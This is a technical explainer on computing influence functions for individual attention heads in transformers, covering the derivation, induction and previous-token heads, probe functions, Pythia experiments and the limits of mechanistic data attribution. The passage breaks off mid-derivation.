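# Influence functions for individual attention heads

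## What are influence functions and attention heads?

An influence function estimates how a quantity computed from a trained model would change if one training sample counted slightly more in training. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model, and machine-learning researchers now use it to connect a neural network's behaviour to specific training data. The quantity is usually the loss, which measures the model's prediction error on a test input, but it can also be a number that describes one part of the network, such as an attention head. An attention head is a small unit that carries information from one position in a text to another. An influence function for an attention head estimates which training texts made that head better or worse at its function.

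### The formula, step by step

Take a model with parameters $\theta$ and training samples $z_1,\dots,z_N$. For a language model, one sample is one training sequence, a stretch of text of fixed length. Training searches for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta).$$

The obvious way to learn what a sample $z$ contributed is to delete it, retrain and compare. That costs a full training run per sample. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from statistics to neural networks: leave $z$ where it is, give it a tiny extra weight $\epsilon$, and work out with calculus how far the minimum moves. The new minimum is

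$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;\bigl[R(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\bigr].$$

Setting $\epsilon=1/N$ amounts to adding a second copy of $z$ to the training set, and $\epsilon=-1/N$ amounts to removing it.

At a minimum the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to every parameter, is zero. The shifted parameters must therefore satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

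For small $\epsilon$ the new minimum lies close to the old one, so a straight-line approximation is good enough for the first term:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)\approx\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H\,(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its entries give the rate at which each slope changes as each parameter moves. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ vanishes, because $\hat\theta$ was itself a minimum. In the term with $\epsilon$ in front, replacing $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ by $\hat\theta$ introduces an error of order $\epsilon^2$, small enough to ignore. What remains is a linear equation with the solution

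$$\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

A list of several million parameter changes is hard to interpret, so the last step translates it into a change in some quantity $f(\theta)$ of interest. Dividing by $\epsilon$ and applying the chain rule gives the influence of $z$ on $f$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,f)=\left.\frac{df(\hat\theta_\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

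Koh and Liang took $f$ to be the loss on a test point, which is why people often describe the formula as "minus test gradient times inverse Hessian times sample gradient". But the derivation works for any number $f$ that depends smoothly on the parameters, which makes it possible to define an influence function for an attention head.

The formula can be checked by hand on a small example. Suppose the samples are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the model is a single number $\theta$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. The mean, 3, minimizes the average loss. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the sample 6 is $3-6=-3$. With $f=\theta$, the influence of that sample is $+3$, so giving it more weight raises the estimate. Removing it means $\epsilon=-1/4$, so the formula predicts a drop of 0.75. The true drop is 1, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The predicted direction is correct, but the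 predicted size is too small because removing a quarter of the data is not a tiny perturbation. With a million samples, the gap would nearly disappear in this model.

### What each factor does

The sample gradient $\nabla L(z)$ is the direction in parameter space in which the loss on $z$ grows fastest. Its length shrinks as the model gets better at predicting $z$, so a sample that the model predicts well has little influence.

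The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a movement of the parameters. The parameters move little in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because moving would worsen the predictions on other samples, and they move far where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points. They tested its effect on a simple classifier that separated handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the test image's label was scored as helpful, but including it showed that many of these images were harmful, such as a 7 drawn so unlike the test image that training on it made the classifier less sure of the right answer.

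Finally, the gradient of $f$ determines how much the parameter shift changes $f$. A sample can shift the parameters a lot and still score near zero if the shift barely changes $f$. The minus sign is there because training moves parameters against the loss gradient.

With the formula in this form, a positive score means that upweighting the sample raises the measured quantity $f$. This is harmful if $f$ is a test loss and helpful if $f$ measures a head's ability. Sign conventions differ between papers, so they need to be checked before comparing rankings. For example, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a paper on language classifiers, defines the score as minus the derivative of the loss, so its positive scores mark samples that support a prediction.

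### From small classifiers to language models

The derivation assumes a loss with a single minimum and a model that sits exactly on it. Neural networks meet neither condition, and networks partway through training are furthest from meeting them. Koh and Liang found evidence that the formula still works, but they tested it on small models. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted effects of removing single images closely matched the effects of retraining without them. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging, they added a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to keep it invertible. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

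The other barrier was the size of the Hessian. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, so even a tiny language model with 14 million parameters has a Hessian with roughly 200 trillion entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC, an approximation that builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. This let them apply influence functions to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest earlier application they knew of was to image models of 300 million. They studied which training sequences made a model more likely to produce a given piece of text. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptrons, the layers that process each position of the text separately, and did not include attention heads.

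The classical formula is still in use. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat EK-FAC as its representative state-of-the-art version. They also object to the formula's foundations, because the Hessian of a large network usually has no inverse, and propose estimating influence by sampling many slightly different sets of weights instead. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) keep the classical formula and EK-FAC, but their $f$ measures what one chosen unit inside the network does. Most of their experiments concern attention heads.

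### Inside an attention head

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next.

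Each layer holds several attention heads side by side, and they are the only components that carry information between positions. A head consists of four matrices. Write $x_t$ for the vector at position $t$. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ produce a matching score between the current position $t$ and every position $j$ up to and including it:

$$s_{tj}=\frac{(W_Q x_t)^{\top}(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

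where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A softmax function then converts the scores for position $t$ into positive weights $A_{tj}$ that sum to one. The full table of these weights, one row per position, is the head's attention pattern. A large $A_{tj}$ means, in the usual jargon, that the head "attends" from $t$ to $j$.

The value matrix $W_V$ extracts information from each position, and the output matrix $W_O$ translates the weighted mixture back into the format of the residual stream:

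$$r_t=W_O\sum_{j\le t}A_{tj}\,W_V x_j.$$

The model adds $r_t$ to the vector at position $t$, where later layers can read it. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. Researchers often study the two pairs separately.

A single head is small. In a model with a residual stream of width 128 and four heads per layer, each of a head's four matrices has 32 × 128 entries, so the head has 16,384 weights, excluding the additive constants. In practice, the software stores all the heads of a layer in shared matrices, and a head's parameter block is the set of slices that belong to it. Those slices still depend on the rest of the network, because the vectors $x_t$ they act on already contain the output of every earlier layer.

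### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Most heads have no simple description, but two kinds do, and they are the main test cases for head-level influence. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …". If each word is one token, an induction head promotes "sat" as the next token, through a mechanism that requires two layers.

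1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "sat" to the first "cat" and writes into the residual stream at "sat" a record that the preceding token was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query at the second "cat". The key at "sat" matches this query, because it now carries the record of "cat".
3. The induction head attends to "sat", copies its identity through the value and output matrices, and so raises the logit of "sat".

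A standard transformer has to split this work across two layers because a matching score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares. Without the record from the earlier layer, nothing at "sat" would distinguish it as the word that follows "cat". Consistent with this, Olsson and colleagues find no induction heads in models with a single layer. The rule also works for any pair of tokens, because an induction head repeats sequences from the present text rather than storing the fact that "sat" tends to follow "cat" in English.

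Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how well this account fits real heads in two-layer models, and published the results alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss was preserved. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token preserved 99%. For the induction head, a simple rule that attended to exact matches, and otherwise to the start of the text, preserved about 65%. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

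Language models predict later tokens in a text better than early ones because they have more context to draw on. Olsson and colleagues found that this ability improves sharply in the same short phase of training in which induction heads appear. They argue that induction heads may be responsible for most of this ability. Their evidence is causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.

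### The prefix-matching score

Researchers use a standard measure, the prefix-matching score, to track how strongly a head behaves like an induction head during training. They generate a sequence of random tokens, repeat it, and measure how strongly the head attends from each token in the repeat to the token that came right after its earlier occurrence. In "lamp seven river ox lamp seven river ox", the score counts the attention from the second "lamp" to the first "seven", from the second "seven" to the first "river", and so on. Because the tokens are random, common word pairs can't explain a high score, so it has to come from the repetition.

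For a sequence of length $L$ that appears twice, the score is

$$s=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}A_{L+i,\;i+1}.$$

Position $L+i$ holds the second copy of token $i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed the first copy. The score runs from 0 to 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.05 at $L=14$. Chen and colleagues draw $L$ at random between 8 and 20, average over 100 sequences, and put the noise level early in training at about 0.1. The scores of the heads they study then rise to a stable 0.4–0.5. A head's formation window is the span of training steps over which its score makes this rise.

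Other groups use the same score with different settings. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, repeat 50 random tokens four times. In Llama-3-8B, they find that about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more and some reach 0.98. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applies the procedure to a model that handles both speech and text, using random sequences of either kind. Because sequence lengths and numbers of repeats differ, scores from different papers are only roughly comparable.

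The score also covers only half of the definition, because it measures where a head attends but not what the head writes. A head could in principle score highly and still promote the wrong token. Crosbie and Shutova consider the score sufficient because high scores single out induction heads, while some less relevant heads also tend to copy. Olsson and colleagues report that the two properties usually occur together, most clearly in the highest-scoring heads. Previous-token heads have a simpler score, the average attention from each token to the one before it.

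### The Pythia models

Nearly all the retraining experiments on head-level influence use Pythia, a family of language models that Biderman and colleagues released in 2023. The models are small by current standards. They are useful because the developers published the training code, the settings and the exact order of the training data.

Each influence score is for a particular training sample, so a researcher has to know which samples a model trained on and when. For Pythia, this information is public. Each training step uses 1,024 samples, so 1,000 steps cover about a million, and Chen and colleagues could score every sample in the windows they chose. Because the data order is public, a researcher can also run a controlled retraining with the same random seed and data order, leave out a chosen set of samples, and attribute the difference in the resulting head to their removal.

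Chen and colleagues trained the four smallest Pythia models from scratch, because the official releases save the model's state too rarely to show a head forming. They selected one previous-token head and one induction head in each model. Layer and head numbers start at zero.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Residual stream width | Previous-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
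| Pythia-14M | 6 | 4 | 128 | layer 2, head 2 | layer 3, head 3 |
| Pythia-31M | 6 | 8 | 256 | layer 3, head 0 | layer 4, head 3 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | layer 3, head 3 | layer 4, head 3 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | layer 4, head 10 | layer 5, head 10 |

In all four models, the previous-token head is one layer before the induction head, which is the order the two-step mechanism requires. The positions alone do not prove that this particular induction head uses the output of this previous-token head, and a model can contain several heads of each kind.

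## How does influence on one head differ from influence on the loss?

A researcher must make two choices to apply the general formula. The first is the quantity $f$, which can be the loss on a test text or a probe function, a differentiable number that measures what a chosen head does on chosen inputs. The second is which parameters may change when a sample gains weight. All of them change in real training, but a researcher can also let only the head's parameters change and hold the rest of the network at its current values. The choices are independent, so there are four possible scores, three of which could be called "influence on a head".

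| What the score measures | All parameters may move | Only the head's block may move |
|---|---|---|
| The loss on a test text | Does training on this sample improve the prediction of that text? | How much does the sample improve the prediction by changing this head's own weights? |
| A probe of the head | Does the sample strengthen the head's behaviour, by whatever route? | Does the sample strengthen the head's behaviour by changing the head's own weights? |

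### Changing what the score measures

The usual score measures a training sample's effect on a test loss with all parameters free to change, so it does not isolate any one head. A sample can score highly by changing the word vectors, the multilayer perceptrons or any mixture of heads, as long as the prediction of the test text changes.

A training sample's influence on a head's behaviour can have the opposite sign to its influence on the loss. Suppose a training text repeats a stock phrase. If the model memorizes the phrase, its loss falls on other texts that contain it. But copying the phrase from earlier in the text then reduces the loss less, so the same training could weaken an induction head.

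Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a comparable split inside trained models. They traced which internal features of a language model lead to its next token and which lead to a high reading on a linear probe, a direction in the network's internal vectors that tracks a concept. Removing the features behind the next token changed that token in 92% to 100% of cases and barely affected the probe reading. Removing the features behind the probe reading lowered the reading and mostly didn't change the generated text. The experiment looked within single prompts, so it doesn't estimate how much two rankings of training data would differ. But the results make it risky to assume that data which matters for the output also matters for an internal part.

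Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, carried the idea over to training data. They replaced the test loss with

$$f(\theta)=\langle v,\,a_\ell(x;\theta)\rangle,$$

where $a_\ell$ is the network's internal vector at layer $\ell$ on an input $x$, and $v$ is a fixed direction that stands for a concept such as "evil". Their formula puts no restriction on which parameters move, so it belongs in the lower left of the table. They had a practical complaint about the loss: influence on a single test text tends to favour training samples that share its wording, even when the researcher cares about a broader behaviour.

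The test of the scores used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on four datasets. Half the examples in each dataset were flawed, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. The highest-scoring samples were then removed, the model was trained again, and another language model rated how "evil" its answers were. The scores worked better than ordinary influence on the loss for all four datasets. They took only slightly longer to compute, at 1,170 seconds per thousand training samples compared with 1,161, because only one of the two gradients changes.

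The direction $v$ can describe a concept spread over a whole layer, whereas a single head's behaviour is a narrower target, but the same formula applies to both. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, defines influence for any differentiable "attribution objective" without referring to the test loss.

### Changing which parameters may move

Researchers who keep the loss and restrict the parameters mostly do so to save computation. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, describe this as a common workaround for models with billions of parameters. They write the influence score as a sum with one term per layer, so a researcher can compute only a few of the terms.

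The choice of which terms to keep affects how well the scores identify harmful samples. Vitel and Chhabra fine-tuned four language models, the largest being Mistral 7B, on language-understanding tasks after deliberately corrupting part of the training data. They scored every sample separately using the word embeddings, each of four groups of attention layers, and the final classification layer. The scores all measured influence on the same quantity and differed only in which parameters they used. For each set of scores, they deleted the 30% of samples that looked most harmful and trained again. Scores from the middle attention layers identified harmful samples better than scores from the embeddings, which earlier work had recommended.

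Adding the layers' influence terms together can hide information, because a positive term from one layer can cancel a negative term from another. This is a reason to look at parts of a network separately, but each part's term still measures influence on the loss. If a sample improves the loss through one head's weights, the head has changed in some way that helps the prediction. It may have become a better induction head, or it may have stopped being one and picked up a more useful function.

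### The formula of mechanistic data attribution

Chen and colleagues make both choices, so their method, mechanistic data attribution (MDA), is in the lower right of the table. The user has to specify three things, $(\mu,\pi,f_{\text{probe}})$.

- The monitoring metric $\mu$ is a score for finding the head and tracking it over training. For induction heads it is the prefix-matching score. A researcher computes it for many heads and many saved states of the model, picks a head that scores highly, and reads off the formation window.
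- The projection $\pi$ selects the parameters that belong to the head. For an induction head, Chen and colleagues take all four matrices. For a previous-token head they take only the query and key matrices, which set where it attends and hold half of its weights.
- The probe function $f_{\text{probe}}$ measures how well the head does its job on a set of probe inputs $\mathcal D_{\text{probe}}$, usually synthetic text. It may be the same quantity as $\mu$, but only $f_{\text{probe}}$ needs a gradient.

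With $\theta_h$ for the head's parameters, the influence of a training sample $z$ is

$$\mathcal I_{\text{MDA}}(z)\approx-\nabla_{\theta_h}L(z,\theta)^{\top}\,\hat H_{hh}^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}f_{\text{probe}}(\theta,\mathcal D_{\text{probe}}).$$

The matrix $\hat H_{hh}$ is an EK-FAC approximation to the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the head's parameters alone. The two gradients are in the opposite order from the earlier formula, but the result is the same because the Hessian is symmetric. The metric $\mu$ does not appear because the researcher uses it only to choose a head and a window.

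Only the derivatives are restricted to the head's weights. The loss and the probe still come from a complete pass through the network, and the head still receives its inputs from every earlier layer. The calculation measures how the loss and the probe would respond if only the head's weights changed.

The derivation in the paper's appendix covers all parameters and gives the unrestricted formula. Chen and colleagues then restrict this formula to the head, which is an extra approximation that does not follow from the derivation. They acknowledge this and describe the result as a localized approximation rather than a full account of the causal paths from data to head. They argue that the restriction reduces computation and noise from other components. Their comparison across heads provides some evidence that the signal stays within heads of the intended kind.

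### What freezing the rest of the network leaves out

In Pythia-14M, one head holds roughly 0.1% of the parameters. To see what happens to a score when the other 99.9% stay still, split the parameters into the head's block $\theta_h$ and the rest $\theta_r$. Write $g_h$ and $g_r$ for the two parts of the sample's loss gradient, and $\Delta_h$ and $\Delta_r$ for how far the two sets of parameters move when the sample gains a weight $\epsilon$. The linear equation for the new minimum then separates into two:

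$$H_{hh}\,\Delta_h+H_{hr}\,\Delta_r=-\epsilon\,g_h,$$

$$H_{rh}\,\Delta_h+H_{rr}\,\Delta_r=-\epsilon\,g_r.$$

The blocks $H_{hh}$ and $H_{rr}$ contain the curvature within the head and within the rest of the model. The block $H_{hr}$ and its transpose $H_{rh}$ describe how changing the parameters in one part changes the gradient in the other.

Freezing the rest means setting $\Delta_r=0$ and dropping the second equation. What remains is

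$$\Delta_h=-\epsilon\,H_{hh}^{-1}g_h,$$

which is the movement that MDA assumes. It is the right first-order answer for a model in which someone trains one head and leaves everything else fixed.

If the rest may refit as well, the second equation gives $\Delta_r$ in terms of $\Delta_h$, and putting that into the first equation gives

$$\Delta_h=-\epsilon\,S^{-1}\bigl(g_h-H_{hr}H_{rr}^{-1}g_r\bigr),\qquad S=H_{hh}-H_{hr}H_{rr}^{-1}H_{rh}.$$

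The matrix $S$ is the Schur complement, and its inverse is the head's block of the full inverse Hessian. Inverting only the head's block of the Hessian therefore gives a different result from inverting the full Hessian and then taking the head's block, unless $H_{hr}$ is zero.

This result differs from the frozen one in two ways. First, the curvature drops from $H_{hh}$ to $S$, because the other parameters can adjust to a change in the head and reduce the resulting increase in training loss. The head therefore moves more easily than it would in a frozen network. Second, the term $H_{hr}H_{rr}^{-1}g_r$ accounts for the sample's direct effect on the other parameters, whose movement in turn shifts the head.

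A model with one head parameter and one other parameter is enough to show the effect. Let

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nabla f=(1,0),\qquad \nabla L(z)=(-1,-3).$$

The probe rises one for one with the head's parameter and ignores the other. The Schur complement is $2-1\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac32$.

| What may refit | What the sample pulls on | Influence on the probe |
|---|---|---|
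| Head only | Head only | $+\tfrac12$ |
| Both parameters | Head only | $+\tfrac23$ |
| Both parameters | Both parameters | $-\tfrac13$ |

The top row shows the restricted score and the bottom row shows the unrestricted one. The two scores differ on whether the sample helps or harms the head.

Raising the head's parameter lowers the loss on the sample, but raising the other parameter lowers it three times as fast. The positive 1 off the diagonal makes the two parameters partial substitutes, so when one goes up, the training loss is lowest if the other comes down a little. When both are free to change, the other parameter rises by $\tfrac53\epsilon$ and the head's parameter falls by $\tfrac13\epsilon$. As in the stock phrase example, the sample would strengthen the head if only the head could learn from it, but another part learns faster and the head weakens.

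In the middle row, replacing $H_{hh}$ by the Schur complement $S$ made the score larger but did not flip its sign. The flip came from the sample's pull on the other parameter. With a single head parameter, the replacement alone cannot flip the sign, because both curvatures are positive numbers. With thousands of head parameters, it can change the direction in which the head moves, which can be enough to reverse a score.

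It is hard to say how often this happens in real models, but there are signs that heads substitute for each other. When Chen and colleagues changed the training data of Pythia-160M, some heads weakened while others grew stronger, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. In Pythia-14M, the changes were at most about 0.1 and mostly went in the same direction across heads. If this pattern holds, the frozen-network picture is safer to rely on for Pythia-14M than for Pythia-160M. The evidence is weak, since the changed data could also have affected each head separately, without any substitution.

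Including all parameters in the formula would not necessarily fix the problem either. EK-FAC treats different layers as independent, so it sets $H_{hr}$ to zero wherever the head and the other parameters are in different layers. If the example's two parameters were in different layers, an unrestricted EK-FAC calculation would also give $+\tfrac12$. It could recover some of the coupling between heads in the same layer, but the approximation removes the rest of the difference from the restricted calculation. So MDA loses less compared with common practice than the example suggests, because the example uses the exact formula.

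### Effects that reach the head through other heads

The probe in the example depended only on the head's own parameter. Real probes also depend on the earlier layers that supply the head's inputs. The full influence therefore has two terms:

$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon}=\nabla_{\theta_h}f^{\top}\,\frac{d\theta_h}{d\epsilon}+\nabla_{\theta_r}f^{\top}\,\frac{d\theta_r}{d\epsilon}.$$

The left-hand term is the direct effect, in which the sample changes the head's weights and those weights change the behaviour. The other term is the indirect effect, which MDA omits. MDA also freezes the rest of the network when it estimates the direct effect.

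For an induction head, the indirect effect can run through the previous-token head, whose output the induction head uses. If a training sample makes the previous-token head attend more sharply to the previous token, that output becomes clearer, and the induction head attends more strongly to the token it should copy, even though its own weights have not changed. If the gradient of the sample's loss with respect to the induction head's weights were zero, the sample's MDA score for that head would also be zero, however much the sample helped it.

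The omission can be as large as the one from freezing. Suppose the probe in the two-parameter example rose by one for each unit increase in either parameter, so that $\nabla f=(1,1)$. The unrestricted score would then be $-\tfrac13+\tfrac53=\tfrac43$, while the restricted score would still be $\tfrac12$ because it uses only the first entry.

Chen and colleagues leave out indirect effects. They considered adding up influence along the whole computational path but rejected this as too noisy. In their example, a previous-token head feeds an induction head. The sum mixes the sample's effects on the two heads, so nobody can tell from it which head the sample shaped.

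This is a good argument against reporting only the total. It is a weaker argument against computing the indirect effect, because the total is a sum of parts that a researcher can keep separate:

$$\mathcal I(z,f)=\sum_c\nabla_{\theta_c}f^{\top}\,\frac{d\theta_c}{d\epsilon},$$

with one term for each component $c$ of the network. The term for the induction head gives its direct effect. The term for the previous-token head gives the change in the induction head's behaviour that comes from changes in the previous-token head's weights. Someone who listed the two side by side would avoid the confusion that Chen and colleagues describe. The gradient of the probe with respect to every earlier component comes out of a single backward pass, so the added cost lies mainly in the sample gradients and the curvature of the extra components.

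Under the exact Hessian, the terms in the sum are not independent causes, since the previous-token head may change partly because the induction head changes. The sum may also be noisy, because each term has its own approximation error, and even a small model has dozens of heads as well as multilayer perceptrons and word vectors. To test whether the noise would hide the signal, one could rank samples by the direct term and by the sum, retrain without the top samples from each ranking, and see which removal changes the head more. Chen and colleagues leave separating these effects to future work.

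Whether to include the indirect effect also depends on the purpose. Someone studying what shaped the weights of one head can reasonably ignore it, but not someone studying why the model learned to continue repeated sequences, because the previous-token head provides half of that ability.

Retraining experiments do not make this distinction. When Chen and colleagues delete a sample, they mask its gradient during training, which removes its pull on the earlier layers as well as on the chosen head. If the head then forms later, the sample mattered to it, but the delay could have come through either the head's own weights or its inputs. A researcher could separate the two by masking the sample's gradient only in the head's parameter block in one run and only outside it in another.

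### The reverse question

All four scores in the table run from a training sample to a change in the model. One can also ask how much a head matters to the model's prediction of a given sample. The two questions sound alike, and the name of one method makes them easier to confuse. Hua, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AttentionInfluence*, switch off certain heads in a trained model and record how much the loss on each text rises:

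$$\text{score}(z)=\frac{L_{\text{heads off}}(z)-L_{\text{all heads}}(z)}{L_{\text{all heads}}(z)}.$$

If the loss on a text rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the text's score is 0.25. The method needs only two passes through the model per text, and it doesn't reweight training samples or compute a gradient or Hessian.

To select pretraining data that calls for reasoning, Hua and colleagues used retrieval heads, which copy relevant information from earlier in a text. To find these heads in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, they built 800 prompts that each listed random keys paired with sentences and asked for the sentence that belonged to a given key. They credited a head when its strongest attention fell on the token the model was about to copy. They switched off the top 5% of heads together, so the score describes the group rather than any single head.

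They then scored a corpus of 241 billion tokens, took the top 20% of texts and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the corpus plus this selection. They trained a second model on the corpus alone. Both models trained for one trillion tokens. Adding the selection raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 45.3. The largest gains were in reasoning and code, where scores rose by 2.7 points on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 3.5 on a programming test (HumanEval). The score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, fell by 2.2 points.

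It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the heads. The selected 20% of texts contain 73 billion tokens, or about 30% of the corpus, so on average they are about one and a half times as long as a typical text in the corpus. Long texts give retrieval heads more to retrieve, but they may also be better training material for other reasons. Comparing the selection with an unselected corpus does not separate these explanations, and a comparison with randomly chosen texts of the same length would have helped.

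Even if the selection works as intended, a text can score high in the method of Hua and colleagues without having helped to build the heads. If a trained model predicts a text full of exact repeats almost perfectly, the text's loss gradient is close to zero, so by the influence formula it barely changes the head. The text still scores high because switching off the induction heads would raise its loss sharply. Early in training, before an induction head has formed, switching it off does not raise the loss, so the same text scores near zero even though it may have a large gradient that pushes the head towards copying.

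## Which behaviour of the head should be measured?

In the MDA formula, only the loss gradient changes from one training sample to the next. The other two factors combine into a single vector $u$:

$$u=\hat H_{hh}^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}f_{\text{probe}},\qquad \mathcal I_{\text{MDA}}(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_h}L(z)^{\top}u.$$

A sample's score measures how far a small gradient step on that sample would move the head's weights along $u$, so the choice of probe determines which behaviour the ranking describes. If a researcher used a probe for attention to the previous token on an induction head, the formula would still return a ranking, but for a behaviour that the head doesn't perform. Chen and colleagues designed one probe for each of their two kinds of head and tested both by retraining.

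### The probe for previous-token heads

A previous-token head only has to attend to the right place, so its probe measures attention and nothing else. The head processes $M$ random sequences of $T$ tokens, and the probe averages the attention from each position to the one before it:

$$f_{\text{prev}}(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}A_{t,t-1}\bigl(x^{(m)}\bigr).$$

The gradient of this probe with respect to the value and output matrices is zero, so MDA leaves those matrices out for these heads.

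### The copy target of an induction head

An induction head has to attend to the right token and promote it. Its probe measures the result of both steps on sequences in which a block of random tokens repeats.

At each position $t$, the definition looks for the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, $\rho(t)=\max\{r<t:x_r=x_t\}$. The copy target is the token that came right after it, $y_t=x_{\rho(t)+1}$. Positions with no earlier occurrence don't count. In the six-token sequence "lamp seven river lamp seven river", the targets are:

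| Position | Token | Earlier occurrence | Copy target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none | none |
| 2 | seven | none | none |
| 3 | river | none | none |
| 4 | lamp | position 1 | seven |
| 5 | seven | position 2 | river |
| 6 | river | position 3 | lamp |

The last row has a target even though the text stops there, because "lamp" followed the first "river". The prefix-matching score would count only positions 4 and 5 in this sequence.

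The probe adds up how much the head's output raises the logit of each copy target:

$$f_{\text{ind}}(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\sum_{t\in\mathcal V(x^{(m)})}\bigl\langle r_t,\;W_U[:,y_t]\bigr\rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the set of positions that have a target, and $r_t$ is the head's output. $W_U$ is the final matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, and its column for $y_t$ is the direction that raises that token's logit.

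Suppose that at position 4 the head puts 0.7 of its attention on the first "seven" and 0.1 on each of the other three available positions, and that its value and output matrices convert "seven" into +2 on the logit of "seven" and each other token into −0.5. The head's contribution to that logit is then $0.7\times2-3\times0.1\times0.5=1.25$. Sharper attention, with 0.85 on "seven" and 0.05 on each of the others, would raise it to about 1.63. Stronger copying, with +2.5 for "seven", would raise it to 1.6 without any change in attention. A training sample can therefore score well by improving either attention or copying, which is why this probe uses all four matrices.

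The probe counts only the head's direct effect on the logits. The induction head in Pythia-14M has two layers after it, which could amplify or cancel its output. Chen and colleagues measured the total effect separately by switching off the head on sequences in which three random tokens appear once and the first two then appear again. They recorded how far the logit of the correct third token dropped. This drop grew over the same training steps as the prefix-matching score, and the retrained models ranked in the same order on both measures. The result supports using the prefix-matching score as a sign that the head helps predict repeated text, but it doesn't compare the total effect with the probe.

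### Why the probes use random tokens

Random tokens keep common word pairs from raising the probe's value, as they do for the prefix-matching score. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives this as one reason for testing heads on repeated random tokens.

A probe on natural text would measure copying and memory together. If a passage mentions "New York" twice, a head could raise the logit of "York" at the second "New" by finding the earlier pair. It could also attend to "New" itself and use an association between "New" and "York" stored in its value and output matrices. Either would raise the probe's value, and the highest-scoring training samples might be texts about New York rather than texts full of repetition. A stored association doesn't help with random pairs, since the right answer changes from one sequence to the next.

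However, random text tests only literal copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy whole words made of several tokens. It identifies the word-copying heads by placing a multi-token word after each half of a repeated random sequence and measuring how much a head raises the probability of the word's later tokens. Random tokens don't form words, so the probe of Chen and colleagues could miss a training sample that improves word copying. Olsson and colleagues report that heads which copy literally also seem to handle looser matches, where the earlier passage only resembles the current one, so the literal probe may not measure everything an induction head does.

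### Why repetitive samples score highly

The gradient of the probe helps to explain which training samples align with it. Chen and colleagues derive this gradient for a simplified objective, the logarithm of one attention weight, with the head's inputs held fixed. Let $t$ be the current position and $j^*$ the position that the head should attend to. From the definition of the softmax,

$$f=\log A_{tj^*}=s_{tj^*}-\log\sum_{i\le t}e^{s_{ti}},\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{tj}}=\mathbf 1[j=j^*]-A_{tj}.$$

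To raise $f$, the matching score of the right position should go up and every other score should go down in proportion to the attention it now receives. The query matrix affects these scores through

$$\nabla_{W_Q}s_{tj}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,k_j\,x_t^{\top},\qquad k_j=W_Kx_j.$$

The chain rule multiplies the two expressions and sums over $j$:

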